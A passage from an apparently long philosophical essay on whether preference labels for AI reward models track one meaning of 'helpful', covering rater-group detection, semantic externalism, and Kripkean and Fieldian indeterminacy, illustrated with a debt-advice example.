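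A method can find groups of raters only if the labels contain evidence of them. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), Saravanan, Salla and Kota describe three populations that all produce a 50-50 split. In one, every rater wavers between the two responses. In another, half the raters firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. In the third, nobody prefers either, but the interface forces everyone to choose. Developers would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and ask more questions in the third. The paper proves that no test based on single anonymous labels can reliably tell such populations apart.

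Asking the same rater twice helps. The researchers define a quantity τ, which measures the stable part of the disagreement, and show that

(how often two different raters disagree) − (how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ/2

In the debt case, two raters picked at random disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If the 60% who chose the explanation and the 40% who didn't always repeat their choices, no rater contradicts themselves, so the difference between the rate of disagreement and the rate of self-contradiction is 48 percentage points. If instead every rater picks the explanation six times in ten, raters also contradict themselves 48% of the time, and the difference is zero. Letting raters abstain distinguishes those who waver from those who are indifferent, which repeating the question does not.

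The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once you know the rater's type, so people who remember their first answer will seem more settled than they are. The method may also need a lot of labels. In the researchers' simulations, each pair of responses had 512 anonymous labels, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of answers and 64 answers with an option to abstain. That is far more than public datasets usually contain.

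Developers can also ask each rater about two different pairs. Suppose that half the raters want explanations and half want plans, and that each rater compares an explanation with a plan twice, once for a debt and once for a visa. Half will choose the explanation both times, and half will choose the plan both times. If instead every rater is indifferent and chooses at random, each of the four combinations of answers will occur a quarter of the time. Each comparison splits 50-50 in both cases, so developers can detect the groups only by looking at each rater's two answers together.

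Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They represent each response by a list of numbers φ and each rater by a list θ. The rater's utility for the response is θ·φ, the sum of the products of matching entries. A comparison shows which of two opposite directions a rater favours. If you could ask one rater about every direction and average the ones they favoured, the result would point along that rater's θ, by symmetry. If many raters each answer one random comparison instead, the average of the directions they favour points along the population's average θ. So one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

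One comparison from each rater isn't enough to find the groups. If half the population has the list θ and the other half has exactly the opposite list, every comparison splits 50-50 whatever θ is. The labels then can't show what people are divided over, such as length or tone, or even that they are divided. Ge and colleagues prove that a second comparison from each rater is enough to determine the whole distribution of raters. Under a slightly stricter condition, one comparison is also enough if raters report whether their preference is strong.

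These results require strong assumptions. Utilities must be linear in the numbers that represent a response, developers must be able to produce pairs that differ in any direction, and all raters' lists must have the same length, so that no rater has stronger preferences overall than another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. That holds in general, but it doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' results, because they assume that raters' preferences are equally strong overall and that developers can compare responses in every direction.

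Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that choices between two options can be insufficient when groups differ systematically, and that developers need richer labels, such as ones with a third option. Recording which rater gave each label would also improve the data and take little effort. Raters usually label many pairs each, but according to Ge and colleagues, datasets typically omit this information.

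### Groups defined in advance

Developers could divide raters by sex, ethnicity or politics instead of searching for groups. Ali and colleagues tried this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

The groups did differ. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives as 27% more so than liberals did. (The figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.)

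Yet people in the same group often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for Fleiss' kappa. The groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44, and men and women both scored 0.38. If women had one standard of toxicity and men another, and both applied them reliably, these figures should have been much higher. A rater's group helps predict their judgments, but these groups probably don't each have their own standard.

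The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini score the results. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores about 5 percentage points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and the gap was similar between White and Black participants' ratings, with White participants' ratings giving the higher scores. Training on women's ratings produced outputs that scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than training on men's ratings did. So the choice of raters affects the chatbot, but GPT-4o mini scored every model, presumably by its own standard. Researchers would have to ask conservatives to find out whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings serves them better.

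The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. It may, but the result gives little support to the idea of several standards. Averaging merges all the ratings into one number, yet it worked almost as well as keeping them separate. This is what we would expect if raters shared a standard, since the average of three noisy measurements is usually better than one of them. The method in the last row probably did so poorly because it left little data to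 train on, as raters gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

### How many groups, and who decides between them?

Critics can object that the developer chooses the number of groups, which could be two, five, or one for each rater. With one group for each rater, the model treats every mistake as part of that rater's own standard. The components of a low-rank model are just as flexible. The developer could replace informativeness and usability with their sum and difference, adjust the weights, and leave every rater's scores unchanged.

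Pluralists have a good reply to the extreme case. Developers can hold back some labels and choose the number of groups with which the model best predicts them. A model that treats every slip as a preference will predict badly. This method doesn't reveal a true number of groups, because finer divisions become worth making as data grows. Pluralists can reply more boldly that there needn't be a true number. Ge and colleagues' theorem is about the distribution of raters, which can be definite even if any division into groups is a convenience, just as people's heights are definite although nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins.

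Halpern and colleagues describe another way to avoid sorting raters into groups, by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. However, the shares don't show which choices were made by the same raters. If the debt pair and the visa pair both split 50-50, a model that always prefers explanations and a model that always prefers plans will together match the shares. So will a model that prefers an explanation for debts and a plan for visas, combined with a model that has the opposite preferences. Developers could therefore end up with several standards that no rater holds.

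Even if the raters are grouped correctly, someone has to decide how much each group counts, whether by choosing the make-up of a jury, choosing a voting rule or favouring the worst-off group. Freedman tested the jury method on simulated raters from three centuries. Most of the sixteenth-century raters gave equality a negative weight and authority a large positive one, while most of the twenty-first-century raters did the reverse. Changing the make-up of the jury or the voting rule could substantially alter the outcome.

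Freedman argues that this is a reason to make the weighting explicit, so that people can inspect and debate it. An ordinary reward model also weights the groups, but the weighting is implicit in its training. Pluralists can also let users choose a standard. That works well for someone who knows they want a plan and says so. But many users won't say, so the chatbot needs a default, and some requests affect people other than the user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already have.

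The remaining objection is that a single rater may have no stable standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varied continuously across raters in the PluriHarms dataset, with no separate group of bad raters for developers to remove. Dividing such raters into groups won't make any of them consistent. A pluralist can reply that the view only requires people to differ in their tendencies. Someone who picks the plan eight times in ten differs from someone who picks it three times in ten, and developers can measure that difference by repeating the question. Most raters in PluriHarms were also more consistent than chance.

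A group's stable tendency could still be a mistake, and Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all persistent disagreement reflects different values. The sixty and the forty may share a standard of helpfulness and disagree only about whether people in debt read long explanations. A model with two scores would fit their choices equally well whether they differed in their standards or only in that belief. A pluralist who says there are two standards has to show that the groups mean different things by "helpful", and cannot show this from a record of their choices, however detailed.

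## The view that a community's usage fixes one meaning despite disagreement

Someone who calls a whale a fish is misusing the English word "fish", not correctly using a private word that covers whales. Some philosophers think most words work this way, so that what a speaker refers to depends on the speaker's community and surroundings as well as the ideas in the speaker's head, a position called externalism.

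If "helpful" works this way, the sixty raters who chose the long explanation and the forty who chose the short plan can mean the same thing by it, even though they would describe it differently. If they do, at least one group is wrong about the debt pair. An externalist can object to pluralism on the grounds that people who share a language usually mean the same things by its words. The target would also cover unlabelled pairs, because an English word can apply to a response that nobody has rated.

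### Elms, arthritis and the people who know

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, retell an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the example, most English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and nothing they believe about the two trees distinguishes them. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must still refer to beeches. It does so partly because English speakers have long used the word for beeches, and partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees. Putnam (1973) called this reliance on experts a division of linguistic labour and suggested that every language community has one. For some words, only a few members can tell what the word applies to, and everyone else relies on them.

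Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, applied a similar idea to what people think. His example has three steps. In the first, a man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

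Burge then changes only the community. The man has the same body, the same experiences and the same history of hearing and saying the word, but the people around him apply "arthritis" to other ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this imagined community the man can't believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis there and he has no other word for it. He believes something else, which is true. So his beliefs differ between the two communities, although he is otherwise the same.

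The same argument applies to a rater. Dana, one of the forty, picks the plan. If people in her community call advice "helpful" when it leaves the person better off, and the explanation would do that, her label is a mistake. If she lived instead in a community where people use "helpful" roughly as we use "handy", for things one can use straight away, the same label would be correct, even though her thoughts as she clicked would seem the same to her.

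In Burge's example, the man accepts the doctor's correction, which suggests that he had been trying to use the word as other people do. Critics can reply that he had his own, broader concept and merely learned to use a different word for it. That doesn't fit his reaction very well, since he thinks he was wrong about his thigh. It would fit a man who insisted that he had meant something else. So it matters whether the sixty or the forty would accept correction.

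Burge remarks that the man could have looked up arthritis in any dictionary. But a dictionary couldn't correct the sixty, because it will define "helpful" as something like "useful" or "giving help", which fits the explanation and the plan equally well. There are also no experts on helpfulness as there are on trees. The closest here is a debt adviser, who knows which lenders will agree to smaller payments and whether people in trouble read long explanations. If the sixty chose the explanation because they assumed that the user would read it, an adviser could correct them, and they would probably accept the correction.

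Suppose, though, the adviser reports that the plan gets more people to call the lender tomorrow, while the explanation keeps more of them out of debt later. A rater who cares more about the later outcome has no reason to defer to the adviser about which counts as more helpful.

There are better experts on some of what "harmful" covers. A rater who thinks it is harmless to recommend mixing two cleaning products should defer to a chemist, and nearly anyone would. But a chemist can't settle whether a joke about a religion is harmful, and it is unclear who could.

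### What if the experts are missing?

A word can apparently have a definite reference without any experts. In another of Putnam's examples, which Mandelkern and Linzen also retell, a planet called Twin Earth looks just like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. This was true before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, because people on the two planets had been drinking and washing in different liquids. An externalist about "helpful" can therefore do without experts if some property determines what the word refers to, as being H₂O does for "water".

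The philosopher David Lewis offered a general account of this in papers from 1983 and 1984. Usage alone never narrows a word's possible meanings down to one. English speakers have called a finite number of samples "water", and these fit "H₂O" and "H₂O until the year 2100, and gin after that" equally well. Lewis proposed that a word refers to whichever candidate best combines fit with usage and *naturalness*. A natural property is one whose instances really resemble each other, as samples of H₂O do but water and gin don't. The fit doesn't have to be perfect, so "fish" can exclude whales even if most speakers once called them fish.

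To apply this to "more helpful", imagine that linguists have collected a thousand times when English speakers called one piece of advice more helpful than another. The percentages here are invented.

| Candidate meaning | Uses it fits | Naturalness | Which response is more helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person better off | 85% | Fair | Whichever has the better effects |
| Tells the person more | 70% | High | X, the explanation |
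| Lets the person act sooner | 70% | High | Y, the plan |
| Is on the list of advice that speakers have so far called more helpful | 100% | None | Neither, as the pair is new |

The list fits usage perfectly, but Lewis can reject it because its members need not have anything in common. Of the other candidates, "leaves the person better off" fits usage best and is reasonably natural, so it would probably be the meaning. In that case, the sixty would be wrong because people in debt do better with the plan, and the raters' votes would only be evidence about whether they do.

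Ordinary usage gives this view some support. People say "I thought that would help, but it didn't", and they stop calling advice helpful when it turns out badly. If "helpful" just meant "informative", they would have no reason to stop, because advice that fails can still be informative.

The trouble is that "better off" could itself mean several things. The person could be better off next week or over a lifetime, and by their own judgement or by someone else's. H₂O has a fairly sharp boundary, whereas these candidates shade into each other, and some of them may fit usage equally well and be equally natural. Lewis's rule then produces a tie. (Some philosophers say that a word in this position refers partially to each candidate.)

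Again, "harmful" does better for some of the cases it covers. Biologists can study injury and poisoning, so when raters judge advice about cleaning products, there is a fairly natural property that the word could refer to. It is harder to find one that covers both poison and insults.

### Dalton, Democritus and the raters

Neither experts nor natural properties can give a word just any meaning. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) describe two requirements on a word's meaning that they think philosophers of very different schools accept. The meaning has to help explain how the speaker reasons and acts, so it can't be too far from how the speaker uses the word. It also has to set a standard that some of the speaker's beliefs can fail to meet, and that standard would be arbitrary if it ignored the speaker's own practice.

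The history of the word "atom" shows how people can disagree widely and still share a meaning. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr each had a different theory, yet it makes sense to say that all four were talking about atoms and gradually got closer to the truth. The Schroeters deny that this just projects today's meaning onto Dalton. He wanted to explain particular observations about tin oxides, carbon dioxide and other substances, and the things we now call atoms were involved in what he observed. Democritus had a similar theory in ancient Greece, but his aims were less precise and he had no experiments, so it would be arbitrary to say that he meant atoms rather than molecules or subatomic particles.

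This is a better model for "helpful" than elms are, because Dalton and Bohr had nobody to defer to. They shared a project, and something real matched what they were investigating. The sixty and the forty also share a project, roughly that of working out what to tell someone who has fallen behind on a debt. If both groups would agree after learning how a few thousand such people had fared with each response, it would be reasonable to say that they had been disagreeing about one thing all along. If they would still disagree after seeing all the results, they are more like Democritus, and choosing a single property as what they mean by "helpful" would be arbitrary.

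Raters get less feedback than Dalton did. They read two responses, pick one, and never find out what the user did. Other English speakers see what happens because they follow advice, then complain about it or pass it on. A defender of this view should therefore appeal to how English speakers in general use "helpful", and treat the raters as a few speakers with little feedback.

But it isn't obvious which community counts. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a language model may belong to many speech communities, because its training text comes from many, and that the meanings of its words may be indeterminate as a result. They add that the same is probably true of people on a smaller scale. A rater might be an English speaker, a member of a profession, and a member of a Slack channel where contractors discuss hard cases. If the sixty were all accountants and the forty all social workers, each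 group might have its own established use of "helpful". On the usage view, the word would then have a separate meaning for each group, as a pluralist would also say.

A defender could reply that the accountants and the social workers think they disagree, which they wouldn't if they meant different things by the same word.

### Moral Twin Earth

In 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment that challenges this reply. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do. In the passage the Schroeters quote, these people treat what is "good" or "right" as especially important when deciding what to do. But a different property guides their use of the words. Perhaps we call an act right because of its consequences, while they call it right because it follows certain rules.

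If usage fixes reference, "right" refers to one property on Earth and another on Twin Earth. So a visitor from Earth who calls a kind lie right doesn't contradict a local who calls it wrong. We accept a similar result for "water", since nobody thinks people on Earth and Twin Earth disagree about the chemistry of one liquid. It is much harder to accept for "right", because the visitor and the local seem to disagree about whether to tell the lie.

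The same thing can happen with "helpful". Suppose two towns have never had any contact. People in one have always used "helpful" for informative advice, while people in the other have always used it for advice they can use at once. Someone from each town is deciding with the other what to tell the user with the debt, and they argue over which response is more helpful. They seem to disagree, but on the usage view they mean different things by "helpful". So the accountants and the social workers might also mean different things, however sure they are that they disagree.

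One response is that a word's role in guiding action fixes its reference. The philosopher Matti Eklund has explored the principle that two words with the same action-guiding role must refer to the same property, however differently people apply them. He remains neutral about whether it is true. If it is, the visitor and the local are talking about the same thing, and so are the two towns, provided that "more helpful" plays the same role in both.

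The Schroeters argue against the principle. They describe a glutton whose whole life revolves around pizza, so that calling something pizza always moves him to pursue it. His word still refers to flat bread with toppings, despite its role in his life. They then invent a word, "N", whose only rule is that you should call an act N only if you have, or go on to have, a certain pattern of motives, choices and feelings towards it. Someone could apply N only to acts of cruelty, or apply it at random, and still follow the rule. The rule therefore gives no reason to think that N refers to one property rather than another. They think it more plausible that a person who calls an act N is expressing a commitment than that they are describing the act.

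If "more helpful" worked like N, preference labels would express raters' decisions about what to tell the user, and there would be no property for the raters to be wrong about. Developers could only count the decisions, as they do on the voting view.

However, "helpful" seems to be more like "pizza". The Schroeters point out that if the glutton lost interest in pizza, he would probably still call it pizza, whereas someone on Moral Twin Earth whose priorities changed might start calling different acts right. By that test "helpful" is largely descriptive, since you can call a floor plan very helpful to a burglar and refuse to hand it over for that reason. "Better" is closer to N, so the usage view is more likely to be right about labels from raters asked which response is more helpful than about labels from raters asked which is better.

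Anthropic's 2026 constitution leaves words like "good" and "ethical" to their normal meaning. This is simplest if everyday ethical talk refers to something definite that is the same for every speaker, but the constitution allows that ethics may instead depend on culture or be indeterminate. The position is reasonable because it lets Anthropic release a chatbot without first settling moral philosophy, though if the ordinary meaning of these words is indeterminate, the parts of the constitution that rely on it are indeterminate too.

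### SmartCredit and the meaning of a score

Even if the raters' word has a definite meaning, a reward model outputs a number, and something has to connect that number to the word. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit to discuss a similar problem. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit has rated her "high risk", and she asks what makes the output mean that. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and its 150,000 or so connections, which doesn't answer her question.

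Cappelen and Dever think the network's outputs get their meaning from its history. People labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and training adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels well. In Kripke's account, a name gets its reference when somebody first gives it to a person or thing, and later speakers pass it on. Cappelen and Dever propose that training against labels can give a network's outputs their reference in a similar way, even though the network never points at anything or intends anything.

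On this account, a reward model's score could represent helpfulness because the developers fitted it to people's answers to a question about helpfulness. If English usage gives "helpful" one meaning, the score would represent helpfulness in that sense.

Cappelen and Dever call their proposal schematic and list several problems with it, which are worse for reward models. In one, a programmer, Pat, labels people in old bank records "high risk" if they defaulted, but gives three others, A, B and C, the same label by mistake. SmartCredit's output could then mean "high risk", as Pat intended, or "high risk, or one of A, B and C", which is what the labelled people really have in common.

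The second possibility is harder to ignore in the debt case than with three mistakes among thousands of cases, because either 40 or 60 of the hundred labels are mistakes if there is a right answer at all. The only thing all the chosen responses are sure to share is that a rater chose them. If the score is about what they share, it is about the raters' choices, and it can't show that those choices were wrong. The score can be about helpfulness only if the raters' intentions count and all hundred raters intended the same thing.

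Pat also has an advantage over most developers, because the records show who defaulted. When the records run out, Pat invents some borrowers and labels them using Pat's own judgement. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a network trained on these cases would represent being high risk or merely being someone Pat thinks is high risk. Preference labels are mostly like the labels for the invented borrowers, because developers seldom have a record of whether a response helped anyone.

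Cappelen and Dever compare two loss functions, which penalise a network for its errors. The Brier score squares the difference between the predicted probability and the truth, while log-loss is the logarithmic penalty that developers normally use for reward models. Suppose SmartCredit assigns a 0.01 probability of being high risk to a borrower who is in fact high risk. If it lowers that probability to 0.001, its Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, but its log-loss rises by 50%. Training with log-loss therefore pushes harder against confident mistakes.

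Suppose that SmartCredit is often badly wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. You could say that its output means "high risk" and that it makes mistakes about speculators. Or you could say that its output means "a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk", in which case many of those outputs are correct. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the right interpretation might depend on which penalty the programmers used.

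In the debt case, with the clumsy paraphrase in the pool, the network trained with log-loss scored the plan 0.31 higher than the explanation. Minimising squared error on the same labels would have given the plan a lead of only about 0.10. The raters would have meant the same thing by "helpful" in both cases. It seems better to say that the two networks have the same target and match it with different accuracy than to say that choosing another formula changed the target.

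Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by asking which interpretation gives the system's users the most knowledge. Consider a reward model that overrates long responses. Its score could mean "more helpful", in which case the model is often wrong about long responses, or it could mean "more helpful, or much longer", in which case it is rarely wrong. Someone who wants to know what to tell a person in debt would learn little from a score with the second meaning. This is a sensible way to choose between interpretations, but a sceptic will say it shows only which interpretation is useful to people, not what the score means.

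### Whether a network can borrow a word's reference

Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, and a reward model usually starts out as a language model. Mandelkern and Linzen begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks mean nothing, but when a student called Luke texts the same sentence, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. He can still refer to Peano, like the speaker who had only overheard Feynman's name, because unlike the ants he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself.

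A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's words may refer even though it has received only text, but they don't claim to have proved it. Whether the words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history isn't enough to fix its reference, even for people. Every sample of water that anyone has called "water" also contained oxygen, so the word's history involves oxygen as much as water. Something else has to explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Kripke's account also required people who pick up a name to intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. Deferring to experts doesn't clearly solve the problem either, because chemists' usage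 varies. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath will accept ordinary water, but one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes may mean something stricter.

Ostertag's objection also applies to preference labels. Every response a rater marked as more helpful is also one the rater chose, and many are longer or more polite than the alternatives. The history of the labels therefore involves the raters' approval as much as helpfulness. A rater can intend to judge only helpfulness, but the label doesn't record that intention.

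Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have any meaning, and that language models can't have the right ones. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she has said that an animal is stuck there if that is what she intended, even if everyone around her can see a piece of sports equipment. When a language model produces the sentence, there is no intention to determine which kind of bat it means. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as though a competent speaker had written it.

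Hattiangadi and Schoubye are only partly right that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. The list is the same when the word first enters the network, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that modern networks then replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this correction and still insist that a difference in numbers isn't an intention. Grindrod also thinks it's a mistake to look for mental states behind the text, because words can be meaningful by depending on a language that already exists.

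This dispute has limited bearing on reward models. A reward model doesn't output the word "helpful", so it can't acquire the word's reference by repeating it. Its score can also be accurate without having a meaning of its own, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer matches the temperature whether or not the mercury refers to anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, developers read helpfulness into the score, but they could still be using the ordinary English meaning of "helpful", and the score could still be right or wrong by that standard.

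### When the meaning is definite and the score misses it

Suppose the externalist is right that "more helpful" has one meaning in English and that all hundred raters intended it. Suppose also that, by that meaning, the plan is more helpful than the explanation. The sixty raters who preferred the explanation are then wrong, but with only those two responses in the pool, the ideal fit still scores the explanation 0.41 higher.

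Dana's label is a mistake in one community and correct in the other, but the same labels produce the same reward model in both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar case for language models. They imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and argue that a model trained on text with the same statistical patterns as English would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English.

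A real reward model does have another source of information. Before it saw any labels, the language model it grew out of had learned from an enormous amount of text in which people call things helpful, sometimes take it back, and explain why. That text reflects the community's usage far better than a hundred clicks do. It could in principle lead a reward model to correct some of its raters' mistakes on new pairs, but only if training connects the score to what the network picked up about the word. (Whether networks favour some concepts over others is something researchers can test.)

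If the reward model's rankings differed from its raters', someone would still have to work out why. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until its results differ from many of its original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer than the people who labelled the cases, found a more useful medical category than cancer, or started following a meaningless pattern in blood chemistry. Cappelen and Dever suspect there is often no settled answer yet to whether such a system's outputs are still about its original subject. Similarly, a reward model that ranked the plan first, against most of its labels, might have corrected the sixty, or it might just favour short paragraphs.

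The reward model's score might also follow a property that nobody has a word for, such as some mixture of length, confidence and politeness. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that a system can produce our words without meaning what we mean by them. They consider making up a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever feature a system detects when its red light flashes. Developers who called a response "good" whenever it scored well would be doing much the same. The score would then almost never be wrong about which responses were "good", but the developers would still have to find out whether the plan was more helpful to someone with a debt.

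## The view that there is no single thing the words pick out

English speakers have called advice helpful without having to decide whether a thorough explanation is more helpful than a plan for tomorrow morning. Perhaps the meaning of "helpful" doesn't settle which is better. If so, the raters' question in the debt case had no correct answer, and neither the sixty who chose the long explanation (X) nor the forty who chose the short plan (Y) misjudged anything.

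A pluralist would also say that neither group is mistaken, but on the grounds that each group means something definite. On the view in this section, even a single rater may not mean anything definite enough to settle which answer is right. Dana, who picked the plan, may never have thought about a case in which the more informative answer was the less usable one. She had to choose an answer, but nothing she had said or thought before then made the plan the right one by her own standard.

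Some arguments that a word picks out no single thing apply to every word in the language, while others apply to only a few. The difference matters because a developer can accept "helpful" being unsettled for some pairs of responses, but not for all of them.

### Plus and quus

The most sweeping argument comes from a 1982 book by Saul Kripke about Ludwig Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) goes through it in detail. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

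x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. So the sceptic says you should answer 5 if you want to keep using "plus" as you did before.

Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest you meant something other than addition by "plus", but he asks what fact about you makes the suggestion false. The sceptic lets you have a perfect memory and complete access to your own mind. If you reply that you learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can ask what you meant by "count", since your past counting also fits some strange rule that differs only for large heaps. You could also reply that you are disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, but you have no such disposition for numbers too large for anyone to add. This reply also makes mistakes impossible. Someone who always forgets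 to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she has correctly worked out some other function.

The same argument applies to preference labels. Suppose every response in a training set is shorter than 2,000 words. When two responses are both under that length, call the more helpful one more "quelpful". Otherwise, call the one with more commas more quelpful. The labels fit "more quelpful" exactly as well as they fit "more helpful". Developers can't rule out the quelpful reading by pointing to their instructions, because the words in the instructions have strange readings too. Defining the target as whatever raters are disposed to choose doesn't help either, because a rater who always falls for confident nonsense would then never be wrong.

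Developers might say the target is what raters *would* choose with unlimited time and knowledge. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument about addition by the philosopher Simon Blackburn. A glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there, so perhaps you have a disposition to add enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing, while you would need a brain the size of the universe to add them. Ideal raters are less far-fetched, but someone still has to decide which changes to a rater count as improvements. For example, a rater who had spent ten years studying debt might well choose differently from one who had spent that time living with it.

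Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in the role of your past sums. They trained models on addition and found that accuracy was near-perfect on sums of the lengths in the training data but collapsed on longer ones. From the outside, such a model looks a lot like someone computing quus. But the researchers could recognise the collapse only because long sums have known right answers. We have no such answers to check a reward model against if it starts behaving strangely on responses longer than any that raters labelled.

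Kripke's argument is too general to explain what is special about X and Y. It applies to "plus" and "longer" as much as to "helpful", and to a comparison between the plan and a page of gibberish as much as to the debt pair. If it succeeded, nobody would mean anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kripke was presenting the argument as it struck him when he read Wittgenstein, not endorsing it.)

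The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein explains it better. On this account, no fact about Jones alone makes his "plus" mean addition. Other people can properly say he means addition as long as his answers agree with theirs often enough and his wrong answers aren't often bizarre. Critics object that this relies on a rule about when to say what Jones means, and the sceptic can ask what makes *that* the rule. Other English speakers would soon correct a rater who preferred gibberish, or who started counting commas at 2,000 words. But nobody corrects a person for calling the explanation more helpful, or for calling the plan more helpful. So if the account works despite the objection, the community's corrections settle the comparison with gibberish and leave the debt pair open, which is a much more believable result than the sceptic's.

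Barman and colleagues point out that speakers face this sort of correction all the time, whereas a model at test time is only scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Labels that developers collected once and never revisited are also a fixed record. Developers who keep gathering labels on their chatbot's latest responses restore some of that correction, but only for the kinds of response on which people correct each other.

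### Newton's two masses

Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) makes a case that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "less sweeping" than Kripke's. In Newton's physics, an object's mass stays the same at every speed, and mass times velocity gives momentum. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that no quantity does both. Rest mass stays the same at every speed, while relativistic mass times velocity gives momentum. An object with a rest mass of 1 kg travelling at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

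Field argues that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton's followers meant by "mass". Each quantity fits part of what they said, and neither fits better overall, so their word *partially referred* to both.

You can accept this without taking quus seriously. Both candidates are respectable physical quantities, so David Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't settle which one "mass" refers to either. The ambivalence was easy to miss. For a car on a motorway, the two masses differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so nobody before Einstein had reason to say which they meant. Informativeness and usability also tend to go together in everyday advice. If you ask when the bank opens, "nine o'clock" is both the most informative answer and the most usable one. Speakers could therefore get by for centuries without deciding what "helpful" means when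 the most informative answer isn't the most usable.

An externalist would prefer "leaves the person better off" to either of these, but that phrase also has competing readings. Field's argument requires only that two candidates fit equally well and differ on the debt pair.

### True on every reading

A word that refers partially can still appear in true sentences. Newton's followers were right that the Earth has more mass than an apple, because that holds for both quantities. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, developed this idea into a general method for vague words, called supervaluation. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

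Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever you draw the line, the blob can't be on both sides of it. Suppose the blob is also on the border of being small. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, since you could make both words precise so that the blob is both. This is a problem for treating "indefinite" as a third truth value, because both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", yet only the first is false. The difference depends on how the words could be made precise together.

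Here are the results for the debt case, where Y2 is the slightly worse paraphrase of the plan:

| Claim | If "helpful" means fully informative | If "helpful" means usable at once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y is more helpful than Y2 | True | True | True |
| X is more helpful than Y | True | False | Neither |
| X and Y are equally helpful | False | False | False |
| One of X and Y is more helpful than the other | True | True | True |

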